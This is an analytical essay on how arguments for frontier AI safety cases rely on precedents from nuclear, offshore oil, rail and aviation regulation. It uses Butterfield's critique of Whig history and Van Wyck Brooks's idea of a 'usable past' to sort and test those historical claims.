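# Whig History and the Usable Past in AI Governance Analogies

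## Safety cases, Whig history and the usable past

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways in Britain have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024 a growing number of researchers have proposed that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should write them too. They argue largely from history, on the grounds that other hazardous industries use safety cases.

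Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out the inference in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The fact is that safety-critical settings, where a failure can kill people or do serious damage, have used safety cases. The premise is that those settings offer techniques that can carry over to frontier AI. The conclusion is that developers should use safety cases to assure frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues add that the premise becomes irrelevant if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques, which they think is partly happening. AI safety cases tend to rest on tests of a finished model, whereas aerospace engineers argue from decisions made throughout an engine's development, with tests as one step among many.

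They first claim that industries have used safety cases "successfully", but leave that word out of the formal version of the claim. The date of a statute can establish that safety cases were used, but establishing success requires evidence that fewer people died because operators had to write them.

In these arguments, a precedent is a past case cited as a reason for a present choice. The past case is the source case and the present one is the target case. If someone cites offshore oil as a precedent for frontier AI, oil is the source and AI is the target. A disanalogy is a difference between the two that weakens or blocks the inference. For example, anyone who holds an AI model's files can copy them in an afternoon, which is impossible with an oil platform. The reference class is the set of comparable past cases that the precedent belongs to, and the base rate is how often an outcome, such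 as a major accident, occurs across that class. If one industry adopted safety cases and then had a good safety record for a decade, that is weak evidence that safety cases work until one knows how the other industries in the class fared.

Arguments of this form are common in current debate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers give their customers safety justifications of the type found in "every other safety-critical market". Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports a looser version from the company's former safety lead, who compared AI with nuclear regulation in general. The choice of comparison has practical consequences. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee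 listed "pre-release safety evidence" among ten gaps to fill, and anyone filling that gap has to decide what form the evidence should take.

### Who writes a safety case and who checks it

Under a safety case regime, an operator must submit a safety case to a regulator. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002) describes how the two divide the work. Wilkinson was a regulator in the offshore safety section of an Australian government department, and he wrote sympathetically about a method his own profession used.

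The operator writes the safety case, on the principle that whoever creates a risk must manage it, and because nobody else knows the plant as well. The operator identifies how a major accident could happen and describes the equipment and management arrangements that guard against it. It then argues that these measures bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, a British legal standard that weighs the cost of a precaution against the size of the risk. Workers must take part because they know what happens in practice. An independent regulator challenges the analysis and can prohibit the activity if the safety case has serious shortcomings. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the plant in a way that departs from it.

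Wilkinson considers preparing a safety case more important than the finished text. The people preparing the case for one 1970s platform noticed excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and the operator spent about £6 million on changes. But he also reports that some well-run installations had poor safety cases, while the safety cases for some poor installations made them look better than they were. Inspectors therefore visit the plant as well as reading its safety case.

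Safety case regimes belong mainly to goal-based regulation, in which the rules set the safety outcome and leave the operator to choose and justify the means. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the design features or procedures required. Wilkinson illustrates the difference with two British factory rules. Under the Power Press Regulations of 1965, nobody could use a power press (a machine that stamps or cuts metal) after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that every dangerous part of a machine be "securely fenced". An inspector can enforce the press rule by checking whether the test took place. To enforce the fencing rule, the inspector must judge whether each machine's fence is good enough, and the factory owner must be ready to argue that it is.

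In practice, regimes mix the two. The UK's *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* prescribe the contents of a safety case in some detail, down to scale diagrams and the maximum number of people expected on board, but leave the operator to demonstrate that the installation is safe.

The factory rules fit badly into a story in which crude prescription gave way to modern goal-setting. The fencing rule restated law from the early 1900s, so here the goal came half a century before the procedure. The procedure also seems to have worked. Many people credited the press regulations, together with active enforcement, with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubted that anyone had done the research to isolate the reason.

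### A short chronology

- 1965: The Nuclear Installations Act makes a licence compulsory for British nuclear plants. One standard licence condition, Wilkinson notes, requires an adequate safety case.
- 1984: After an explosion at Flixborough in England (1974) and a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy (1976), new regulations oblige manufacturers handling dangerous substances onshore to write safety reports.
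- 6 July 1988: Fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea kill 167 people.
- 1990: Lord Cullen publishes his inquiry report, the findings and recommendations of the official investigation. The first of 106 recommendations, which Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*, quote, is that operators submit a safety case for each installation.
- 16 November 1992: The UK Government makes the offshore safety case regulations. All but one take effect on 31 May 1993.
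- By 2002: Britain's railways have safety cases too, according to Wilkinson, who gives no starting date.

Feakins and colleagues say that Britain formally introduced the safety case for the nuclear industry in 1965. Wilkinson dates the Act to that year but mentions the licence condition in the present tense, so that account doesn't establish when the regulator first imposed it.

There is plenty of evidence that safety cases were used from the 1990s onwards. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, and that all but one, which arrived from Norway a day late, met the deadline. These figures show impressive compliance but don't measure whether platforms became safer.

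Sources disagree about how successful safety cases have been. Wilkinson observes that the safety case keeps expanding into new areas and infers that "this alone tells us something about the worth and success" of the idea. The spread may be weak evidence of success, since regulators would be slow to extend a tool they had seen fail badly. But the dates suggest another reason for it. Governments turned to safety cases after disasters, as the European Union did again after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, when it extended the safety case to offshore installations across Europe. A government under pressure to act may copy whatever respectable model is at hand before anyone has measured its effects. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, Thompson and Taylor, two consultants who want to keep the British offshore regime, asked whether a document of more than 800 pages really improves safety or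 mainly keeps consultants busy.

### Whig history and presentism

Wilkinson's inference from spread to worth resembles a pattern that historians have distrusted for most of a century. The Whigs were an English political party, and historians who sympathised with them told England's past as the growth of personal liberty and of Parliament's power against the Crown. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield attacked the tendency to praise revolutions so long as they succeeded and to write a story that is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Whig history now means any history told as progress towards the present, in which the teller judges past people by whether they contributed to that progress.

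Butterfield's second chapter explains how an honest historian comes to write this way. The historian starts with the present in mind and looks for its likeness in the past. This gives the historian a rule for sorting people into those who furthered progress and those who obstructed it, and for choosing which facts to keep. The historian then draws a line through the chosen events, for instance from Martin Luther through a succession of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield warns that it is easy to forget that the line is "merely a mental trick" and to treat it as a line of causation. A supposed root or anticipation of the present may turn out to be only "a misleading analogy". Finally, historians draw lessons from their own arrangement of events and present them as lessons that history has taught.

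His remedy was for historians of the sixteenth century to ask why people then were so given to persecution, rather than to ask, with an eye on the present, to whom we owe our religious liberty. The equivalent for safety regulation would be to ask why capable engineers and inspectors in the 1970s thought detailed rules were the right way to run an oil platform. This may turn up reasons, some of which could still hold, while people who ask who gave us the safety case will tend to find pioneers and laggards.

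A list of dates from 1965 to 2002 is open to the same suspicion. It leaves out every industry that considered safety cases and decided against them, and every year in which nothing changed, so each entry seems to lead to the next. The wording can strengthen this impression. The 1984 regulations required "safety reports", but Wilkinson announces at the outset that he will use "safety case" for both. This is a harmless convenience, but a reader who misses the announcement will think the law had one continuous institution when it had separate ones.

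Butterfield's book has well-known faults. In a 2012 essay for the American Historical Association, William Cronon points out that Butterfield stretched "whig" to cover any narrative in which something gets better, and that he named almost none of the historians he was attacking. Butterfield himself saw a deeper problem. He thought history becomes more Whig the more its author abridges it, and every historian has to abridge. Cronon concludes that some whiggishness is inescapable and that historians should avoid its worst forms, for example by showing that the path to the present was not straight and by understanding people on their own terms. This matters for AI policy, where writers often have to fit an industry's history into a sentence. Butterfield's argument is compatible with real improvement. Offshore work may well have become safer after 1992, and safety cases may be the reason, but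 the mistake is to assume so just because safety cases are the regime we ended up with.

Presentism, the wider term, means reading the past through present concerns, categories or values. Historians have mostly used the word as a criticism, though they disagree about how far anyone can avoid presentism. John Q (2022), in *All history is presentism*, quotes the Harvard historian David Armitage, who calls it "a term of abuse" for interpretation biased by present preoccupations. Lynn Hunt, as president of the American Historical Association, distinguished two senses in her 2002 column *Against Presentism*: interpreting the past in present-day terms, and a shift of interest towards recent periods at the expense of distant ones. Only the first matters for precedents. Hunt worried that it encourages self-congratulation, since our forebears always fall short of our standards, but she also granted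 that new concerns bring forgotten parts of the past to light.

Whig history is a kind of presentism that includes a belief in progress. A writer can be presentist without that belief, for example by describing offshore regulation as a long decline into paperwork and judging each decade by what an AI company would find convenient now. That writer would still misread the people involved.

### What Brooks asked for

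A usable past is a selection from history made to serve a present purpose. Olick (2007) goes further in *From Usable Pasts to the Return of the Repressed*, calling it "an invention or at least a retrospective reconstruction". The phrase comes from the American critic Van Wyck Brooks, whose essay "On Creating a Usable Past" appeared in *The Dial* on 11 April 1918. Brooks was writing about American literature, not about regulation or learning from accidents.

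*Usable pasts* (2024), a close reading of Brooks's essay, lays out his complaint that American novelists and poets had no tradition to build on, so each began alone and few developed fully. Brooks blamed the professors of literature. He thought they had absorbed the values of a commercial country, and that they treated the literary past as closed and perfect and the writing of their own day as a failure. The common mind was left with "a past without living value". Europeans had done better because writers such as Carlyle and Michelet had made pasts that their successors could use. Brooks also noticed that Italians and the British understood French history differently because they needed different things from it, and he saw no reason why Americans should not look at their own literature with their own needs in mind.

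Brooks asked for a study of tendencies rather than a collection of great books. Above all, he wanted to know why gifted writers such as Ambrose Bierce, Stephen Crane and Herman Melville had gone wrong. He thought that writers who knew others had wanted the same things and met the same obstacles might feel less isolated and work together. His usable past was largely a record of failure, unlike a list of industries that adopted safety cases.

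Brooks wrote openly that the spiritual past has no objective reality and "yields only what we are able to look for in it", in a passage that RealClearBooks' *The Use and Abuse of History* (2022) reproduces. Thirteen years later, Butterfield described almost the same thing as a fallacy. He wrote that a historian who begins with the present in mind has "a magnet" that draws out of history whatever he goes to look for. Brooks limited his claim to the *spiritual* past, by which he seems to have meant tradition and inspiration. He did not extend it to facts such as dates and death tolls. Still, his own work shows the risk of choosing from the past in this way. Dowell, in *Van Wyck Brooks and the Progressive Frame of Mind*, finds that in two books of the same period Brooks subordinated individual writers and works to his thesis about why American literature had failed.

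For a poet the risk may be worth taking. A young novelist encouraged by a partly imaginary Melville can still write a good novel. But a precedent in a safety argument serves as evidence that a measure will have a certain effect, and if the measure never had that effect in the source case, a regulator who copies it takes on the burden without the protection. The historian H. W. Brands, in *A usable past*, asks whether a past can be useful if it isn't true. He answers that people who come looking for ammunition will find history more useful than they expected if they approach it with an open mind. But he promises them a broader understanding of human beings, while a regulator needs to know whether a particular measure worked.

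Selection itself cannot be the fault, since nobody can cite the whole of the past, and people look up the Piper Alpha inquiry in the first place because they have a purpose. The difficulty in making a past both usable and accurate is to select for a purpose and still be able to find out that the past does not support it.

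## Identifying the historical claims in AI safety case papers

To check whether the past supports an argument, a reader first has to identify the historical claims it uses. In papers on AI safety cases, most of these claims take up only a sentence or two near the beginning, with a few citations, before the authors move on to AI.

A reader can extract the historical claims by copying out every sentence that mentions another industry or an earlier period, together with its citations. Words such as "already", "traditionally", "emerged" and "adapted from" often mark these sentences. The reader can then split compound sentences until each entry is a single statement that could be false while the others are true, and note which country and part of the industry it covers, and whether the law there requires safety cases or companies choose to write them.

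A single word can imply a historical claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract of *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and promise to explain why they "may also be a useful tool" in governing frontier AI. The "also" implies that safety cases have been useful in those two industries, although Buhl and colleagues have said only that they are common there. The implied claim deserves its own entry in the list.

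### Five kinds of claim

An existence claim is that some industry uses safety cases. A statute, a standard or a regulator's file can settle it. An origin claim is about when and why people began using them. Dates are fairly easy to check, but evidence of the reason has to come from documents written by the people who made the decision. A spread claim is that other industries followed. Checking it requires a dated list of adopters and, preferably, of industries that considered safety cases and declined.

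An effectiveness claim is that safety cases made something safer, or at least made danger easier to spot. Establishing this requires some idea of what would have happened without them. A transfer claim is that what held in earlier industries will hold for frontier AI, which depends on how similar they are.

Sorting these claims by kind matters because readers easily take evidence for one kind as evidence for another. Wilkinson did this when he inferred the value of safety cases from how widely they had been adopted.

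### The claims and their citations

Two papers from 2024 did much to start the current discussion of AI safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* in March, and Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the second paper in October. The British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its research plans in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). In 2025 it published *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, with an accompanying post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*. In November 2025, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review for policymakers, also discussed safety cases.

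Several of these authors rely on Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), a review of how British industries use safety cases, written to see what healthcare could learn from them. The main historical claims follow, with the evidence their authors cite.

| Kind | Who makes the claim | Their words | What they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Clymer and colleagues | "used in six industries in the UK" | Sujan and colleagues |
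| Existence | Buhl and colleagues | "used in many safety-critical industries" | The Health Foundation (2012), Inge (2007), Sujan and colleagues |
| Existence | The Institute's 2025 post | "a widely used technique" | Favaro (2023), Sujan and colleagues, Bloomfield (2012), Inge (2007) |
| Existence | *International AI Safety Report 2025* | "adapted from other safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering" | Eight works |
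| Origin | Buhl and colleagues | "In response to accidents in the 1960s-80s" | Kelly (2017) |
| Origin | Feakins and colleagues | "first introduced formally in the U.K. for the nuclear industry in 1965" | Haddon-Cave (2009) |
| Spread | Buhl and colleagues | "safety cases have spread to a variety of industries" | One work for each of five industries |
| Effectiveness | Buhl and colleagues | "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases" | Habli (2021) |
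| Effectiveness | Buhl and colleagues | "practitioners mostly consider them effective" | Rinehart (2017) |
| Transfer | Buhl and colleagues | "the conditions of the frontier AI industry favor the use of safety cases" | Their own comparison |
| Transfer | The Institute's 2024 post | "unique characteristics and a higher level of uncertainty" | Nothing |
| Transfer | *International AI Safety Report 2025* | "their suitability for general-purpose AI systems remains contested" | Nothing |

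The citations are not fully independent. Clymer and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues and the Institute all cite the same review, by Sujan and colleagues. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report takes its definition of a safety case from the two 2024 papers. A minister's adviser who finds the same statement in all four documents may therefore be relying on a single review. Citing a review is proper, but the adviser should check what it covers before counting the documents as separate evidence.

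### Which industries use safety cases

The existence claims have the best support of the five kinds. As early as 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* listed four sectors that required explicit safety cases: military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear. It added that other standards contained equivalent requirements under other names, such as a "functional safety assessment". Counting these equivalents makes the list much longer.

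Clymer and colleagues restrict their claim to the UK. Both Buhl and colleagues and the Institute's 2025 post drop that restriction and replace "six industries" with "many" or "widely used". Buhl and colleagues have some grounds for the wider wording, since they also cite American nuclear and European rail documents. But a reader who traces "widely used" back to a review of British practice should restate the claim as one about the UK.

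Aviation needs more care than the others because civil and military practice differ. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, written for air accident investigators, Zotov (2021) observes that safety cases are required in offshore oil but "not yet widely mandated in aviation". Some operators write them anyway because they see a benefit. For military aviation, Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its supporting argument and evidence.

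The claim that "aviation uses safety cases" is true of British military aircraft and some civil operators, but it would mislead a reader who pictures an airline that may not fly until a regulator has accepted its safety case. This matters because commercial flying is very safe, and the reader may give safety cases part of the credit for that.

Buhl and colleagues name autonomous vehicles alongside nuclear power and aviation. Companies do write safety cases for self-driving cars, but the industry is young and itself relies on AI. Its safety cases show that the method has been tried on an AI system, but the industry doesn't have decades of experience with it.

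### When and why safety cases began

According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases began as a response to failure. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative.

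Feakins and colleagues start instead from British nuclear regulation in 1965. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, refer to six decades of acceptance, which also implies a start in 1965. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, where "grounded" means based on long-established safety practice.) Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is little extra evidence for that date. An earlier paper of his, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s.

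These accounts are mostly compatible because they date different events. Nuclear engineers may have written the first safety cases in the 1950s, the law may have first required them in 1965, other industries may have followed after their own disasters, and researchers may have worked out the theory last. The 1965 date is uncertain, since the licence condition that requires a safety case may be later than the Nuclear Installations Act. If the practice began in the 1950s or in 1965, the accidents of the 1970s and 1980s can't explain why safety cases exist, only why more industries adopted them.

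"Six decades of acceptance" is also a stronger claim than that safety cases were first used six decades ago. Offshore operators in Britain came under the safety case regulations only in 1993, so the figure for that industry is closer to three decades.

Safety engineers handle these dates loosely even in their own teaching. A lecture slide in Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) gives a brief history that lists the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s, then the Piper Alpha and Clapham rail disasters, both marked "1990s" although they happened in 1988. Kelly may have meant the years in which the rules changed, and an error on a slide is minor, but the order of events is most of the evidence in a story about accidents prompting reform. On the same slide, Kelly is fair to the older engineers, describing them as "not ignorant of safety" and noting that they had their own standards,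 which were often prescriptive.

Zotov mentions another source, the 1972 Robens report on workplace safety in Britain, for the idea that an operator should "make a case" that a system is safe.

The origin a writer gives for safety cases affects which parallel with AI seems natural. If safety cases grew out of nuclear licensing, the nearest parallel is a government deciding how to admit a new and poorly understood technology. The parallel is instead the reform of a mature industry if safety cases grew out of disasters that existing rules had failed to prevent, but frontier AI has few detailed safety rules that could have failed. A writer who cites the accidents as the origin and the nuclear industry as the model should check whether the same history supports both.

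### Spread as a substitute for success

Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases became more common because they are "seen as more comprehensive and flexible" than older approaches. This is a claim about opinion, and they cite no source for it. It may well be right, but it would be equally true if regulators held that opinion and were mistaken.

Their list of adopters is also weak on security, for which they cite a 2017 paper by Alexander and others. Feakins and colleagues quote what appears to be the same paper for the opposite purpose, because Alexander and his co-authors warn of "practical challenges in moving to security cases" and of significant differences between the two fields. A paper about whether an industry could adopt safety cases doesn't show that it has. Feakins and colleagues give their own list, which runs from cars and healthcare to high-rise buildings and ends with "AI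 systems themselves". That is harmless as description, but an argument that AI should adopt safety cases because so many other fields have can't count AI among those fields.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases are effective, and explain that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. They also cite three critical works, including Leveson's, which warn that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. In the method's favour, they cite practitioners' positive opinions and its standing as recognised best practice in the UK. Both carry some weight. People who have written safety cases for years have seen what the work reveals, but they have also invested their careers in it and rarely see the same plant run without a safety case.

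A few pages later, Buhl and colleagues are less cautious and call safety cases "an effective and scalable way to assess if a system is safe enough". They could reply that this sentence is about assessment, not accidents, and a method can indeed be good at revealing gaps in an argument even if nobody knows its effect on death rates. A careful reader would therefore list two separate claims, that safety cases reveal gaps and that they reduce accidents. The first is easier to support. The missing shutdown valves in Wilkinson's example are direct evidence of a safety case revealing a gap, but only indirect evidence about accidents.

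Clymer and colleagues do not claim that safety cases have a record of success. They report Leveson's complaint that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice, along with a similar criticism by Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft. As a partial remedy, they propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case".

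### What the authors say will carry over

The Institute is cautious about applying safety cases from other industries to frontier AI. In its 2024 post, it borrows the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case but warns that frontier AI lacks the established theory and practice of industries that already use safety cases. Researchers disagree widely about which safety methods work, and the methods depend on open scientific questions. In its 2025 post, the Institute goes further and admits that nobody can yet write a "full and correct" safety case for frontier AI.

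In the 2024 post, the Institute says it expects many lessons to transfer from the AI safety case sketches that researchers write now to later, more capable models. A reader searching for the word "transfer" could easily mistake this for a prediction that lessons from oil platforms will carry over to AI. Even within AI, the Institute calls experience with less capable models "helpful but insufficient".

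Buhl and colleagues argue at greater length for transferring safety cases to AI, and include a table of conditions that favour safety cases over fixed rules. They also say that safety cases may be inadvisable if certain problems of method and review go unsolved, and that decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods are more robust.

Clymer and colleagues give a good example of borrowing on a small scale. They recommend deliberation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, but note that they do not mean to "valorize all of the particularities" of those meetings. They name the features they want: outside experts, public participation, a record of discussions that don't reveal trade secrets, and a formal vote. Readers can check whether each feature exists and consider whether it would suit AI, whereas a claim such as "Aviation uses safety cases" gives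 them much less to check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates evidence from other fields from evidence about AI in its chapter on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The report says that research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability, but that there is little concrete evidence for most such measures in an AI context. Writers on safety cases could make the same two claims about safety cases if they had evidence that these work in other fields.

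### The charge that AI borrowed only the name

The inference that Feakins and colleagues find in the two 2024 papers uses only two of the five kinds of claim. It starts from the fact that safety-critical settings have used safety cases, which is an existence claim. It then assumes that those settings offer useful techniques for frontier AI, which is largely a transfer claim. Feakins and colleagues add the condition that at least one relevant technique must transfer, because they believe that AI researchers are close to failing to meet it.

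Their main complaint is that AI safety cases rest on tests of a finished model. In the engineering tradition, a safety case is a through-life document, which the developer starts at the design stage and keeps up to date until the system is retired from service. For a frontier model, this would mean recording, for example, how the developer changed the training data to limit what the model learned about biological weapons.

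Feakins and colleagues also have smaller complaints. One published diagram supports a claim directly with evidence and leaves out the argument that should connect the two. Hilton and colleagues write of a separate "pretraining safety case", which Feakins and colleagues think breaks up an assessment that should cover the whole system. Clymer and colleagues propose turning guidelines for safety cases into hard standards wherever possible, which Feakins and colleagues think contradicts the goal-based regulation that safety cases come from.

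The charge about timing fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well. They say they focus on deployment decisions, and they write little about design, although they want auditors to keep monitoring a system after release. The charge fits Buhl and colleagues less well. They too use deployment as their main example, but they call the safety case a living document and describe what to do with it at each stage. They say a developer should sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards and find gaps, keep records throughout, and after release track whether each safeguard performs as well as assumed in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief.

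The objection to hard standards is weaker. Clymer and colleagues point out that regulators often combine judgement with clear-cut requirements, such as a rule that an aircraft's navigation system must fix its position to within ten nautical miles at a set reliability. A mixed regime for AI would fit older practice, including Britain's offshore regulations of 1992.

Feakins and colleagues also make a historical claim that needs checking. They write that testing a finished product without considering earlier decisions "would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry", but they cite no evidence for a claim that covers every such industry. They mainly compare good practice in the older industries with what AI researchers have actually written so far. Actual practice in the older industries was patchier. They themselves mention Kelly's 2008 criticism of safety cases as "shelf-ware",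 and Wilkinson found documents that made poor installations look better than they were. An AI developer who writes a safety case late and files it away may be following the older industries more closely than this comparison suggests.

### Whether the argument needs safety cases to have worked

Feakins and colleagues leave the word "successfully" out of their fact, but their premise still implies that safety cases worked, because it calls the techniques "useful". Suppose operators had written safety cases since 1965 and had exactly as many accidents as they would have had without them. The fact would still be true, but the premise would be doubtful, because it is hard to see in what sense those settings would then offer *useful* techniques for assuring safety.

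A defender could reply that techniques can be useful even if the regime around them failed. Engineers, for instance, keep hazard logs, which are running records of known dangers and the response to each. These logs might help an AI company even if no regulator ever improved safety by demanding an 800-page document. The reply is reasonable, and it suits Feakins and colleagues, who don't want to import everything and expect many of the older quantitative methods to struggle with AI. But the defender would then need evidence that hazard logs themselves helped, and the long history of safety case regimes would provide little of it.

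Proponents could also avoid this problem by relying less on history. The main argument of the Institute's 2024 post is that developers take different approaches and the field moves fast, and that an argument tailored to each system can accommodate both. That argument would survive if every sentence about other industries were removed. Much of Buhl and colleagues' argument would survive too. They reason that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, that fixed rules would go out of date, and that a handful of rich companies can bear the cost. Feakins and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that past use explicitly forms the justification for both 2024 papers. Their claim is closer to true of Clymer and colleagues, who introduce the safety case through its use in six industries and spend little time defending the choice.

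Even so, Buhl and colleagues still rely partly on the older industries. When they say that an explicit argument can expose flaws in reasoning, they cite the Health Foundation and Sujan and colleagues, who drew on experience in those industries. So they still make a modest claim of effectiveness, about finding mistakes.

How much evidence the argument needs that safety cases work depends on what the author wants done. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to start producing safety cases now, partly to learn how, and ask governments only to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Trying a method requires less proof than making it law, and a method with an uncertain record may be better than an unorganized collection of test results. But the critics' point about false assurance also applies to a trial. If a polished safety case makes a company's board more willing to release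 a dangerous model, even an experiment could do harm. The premise to test against the historical record is therefore that operators who had to write safety cases, and regulators who had to read them, caught more dangers than they would have under the realistic alternative, and did not become so reassured that they missed others.

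## Testing a history of safety cases for Whig assumptions

A short history can mislead even if all its dates are right. Buhl and colleagues cover some sixty years and eight sectors in about a hundred words on the origins of safety cases. In outline, they say that design rules failed, safety cases emerged as the alternative, and safety cases then spread. Before doing any archival research, a reader can ask what Buhl and colleagues left out to keep the account so short, and whether the omissions all favour the same conclusion. Butterfield's book is the usual starting point for this kind of test, although historians have disputed much of it.

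### How shortening a history makes it Whig

Butterfield thought that specialists start writing Whig history when they step back from their research to fit their findings into a larger story. During the research, they forget why they began and may end up absorbed in "Marie Antoinette's ear-rings". To tell the larger story, they have to discard nearly everything they know, and the easiest rule is to keep whatever matters from our own point of view. Butterfield thought the real purpose of the doctrine that we study the past for the sake of the present was to give historians "an excuse for leaving things out".

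Butterfield objects that selecting events by their resemblance to the present changes the story, whereas a fair summary would only shorten it. The selection removes whatever made the original complicated. The remaining events look alike, so the writer presents them as one continuous development. The argument then becomes circular. A historian who believes the Protestants were fighting for the future picks out modern-sounding sentences from Martin Luther, which then seem to confirm that belief.

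The line also changes what people seem to have wanted. When Luther is placed near the start of a line that ends in religious liberty, he appears to have been aiming for it. Butterfield preferred to see the modern world "emerging from the clash of both Catholic and Protestant", with results that neither side had planned. Luther depended on princes who had ambitions of their own, and nobody knows how he or they would have fared without the other.

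Because of this tangle, the only causal claim Butterfield considered safe was that the whole of the past produced the whole of the present, which doesn't help anyone choose a regulation. But he was writing about gaps of four centuries, and he allowed that a historian can trace events "with some probability" from one generation to the next. The history of safety cases spans one or two working lives, and many of the statutes and inquiry reports survive, so claims about its causes are worth testing.

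### Four separate faults

Butterfield did not distinguish his complaints from one another, so anyone using them as a test has to separate them. Four of them matter for precedents.

A writer treats the present as a destination by describing earlier arrangements as steps towards ours or as failures to get there. They select winners by recording the people and methods that prevailed and leaving out those that lost. Anachronism means attributing later concepts or purposes to people in the past. A writer omits conflict and chance by presenting a result as the natural answer to a problem when people fought over it or it depended on an event that might not have happened.

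These faults often occur together, but a writer can commit one without another. In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, Chang (2020) describes a plaque outside Mill Hill Chapel in Leeds that names Joseph Priestley, minister there from 1767 to 1773, as the "discoverer of oxygen". Priestley called his gas dephlogisticated air. The concept of oxygen belongs to his rival Antoine Lavoisier, who won their argument. The plaque is therefore anachronistic and treats modern chemistry as the endpoint, yet it credits the loser. Chang calls siding with the winner "triumphalism" and distinguishes it from whiggism. He even thinks the plaque's whiggism does some good, because it makes people question the familiar story that Lavoisier was the father of modern chemistry.

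Historians of technology have objected in particular to histories that select for successful technologies. In *Technology's Storytellers* (1985), John Staudenmaier surveyed two decades of articles in his field's main journal, *Technology and Culture*, and complained that few of them dealt with failed technologies or with the workers who had to live with successful ones. He argued that if historians study only the designs that succeeded, each design looks like the one technically correct answer, and readers can't see the interests behind the choice.

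David Edgerton, in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), objected to the fixation on novelty. Historians who follow inventions only until they are first adopted miss the old methods most people kept using, and they tend to treat wide use as proof of importance. Edgerton would ask how much better a technology was than the best alternative at the time.

Both arguments apply to safety cases, even though these are a regulatory technique rather than a machine. Prescriptive rules remained in use, even offshore, and a history of new safety case regimes will make them look more obsolete than they were. Historians are also unlikely to write about a regime that a ministry considered for six months and dropped.

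### Which faults survive the defence of presentism

The obvious reply to a charge of Whig history is that every historian chooses what to include from the standpoint of their own present. If that alone makes an account Whig history, the charge applies to every account, including the accuser's own.

The test is difficult partly because the charge of Whig history has changed its meaning. Jardine, in *Whigs and Stories* (2003), found that general historians mostly ignored Butterfield's broad use of "Whig", while historians of science took it up. The earliest instance he traced among them is from a 1961 conference, where Peter Laslett, a historian of English society, asked what it meant to be a scientist in the seventeenth century, when the people concerned did not regard science as an activity in itself. By the 1970s and 1980s historians of science were using "Whiggish" mainly for conceptual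 anachronism, which means applying our categories to people who lacked them, as when someone writes about Aristotle's "biology" or Descartes's "epistemology".

Jardine points out that this is the one kind of present-centred history missing from Butterfield's book. Butterfield worried about people who read later results into earlier events, for instance by treating Magna Carta, a feudal document written for a feudal setting, as a charter of modern liberty. Jardine calls the new meaning "a turn for the worse" because it reduced a serious problem to quibbles about individual words.

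The historians Adrian Wilson and T. G. Ashplant, whom Jardine cites as examples of the newer concern, stated it more generally in 1988. They traced anachronism to what they called present-centredness, the fact that a historian has to begin from the perceptions and concepts of the present. If they are right, good intentions are not enough. A writer can collect the evidence fairly and still sort it into categories that nobody at the time would have recognised, so a reader has to check the categories as well as the facts.

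Armitage (2020), in *In Defense of Presentism*, tries to rescue the word. (The phrase "a term of abuse", which others have credited to him, is one he quotes from the historian Alex Walsham.) He counts five things that historians have meant by presentism:

- history told as progress towards the present, as in Butterfield's Whigs
- the view, which he associates with the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, that all history answers to present needs
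- the present-centred analysis that Wilson and Ashplant described
- neglect of distant periods in favour of recent ones
- a culture in which the present crowds out both past and future

Armitage makes little effort to defend the first. He thinks it implausible for historians to deny that they choose their subjects because of present concerns. He also defends several practices that a strict ban would rule out, such as using modern genetics to study an ancient plague, or using the past to show that present arrangements were never inevitable. He argues that a total ban would make it impossible to explain causes.

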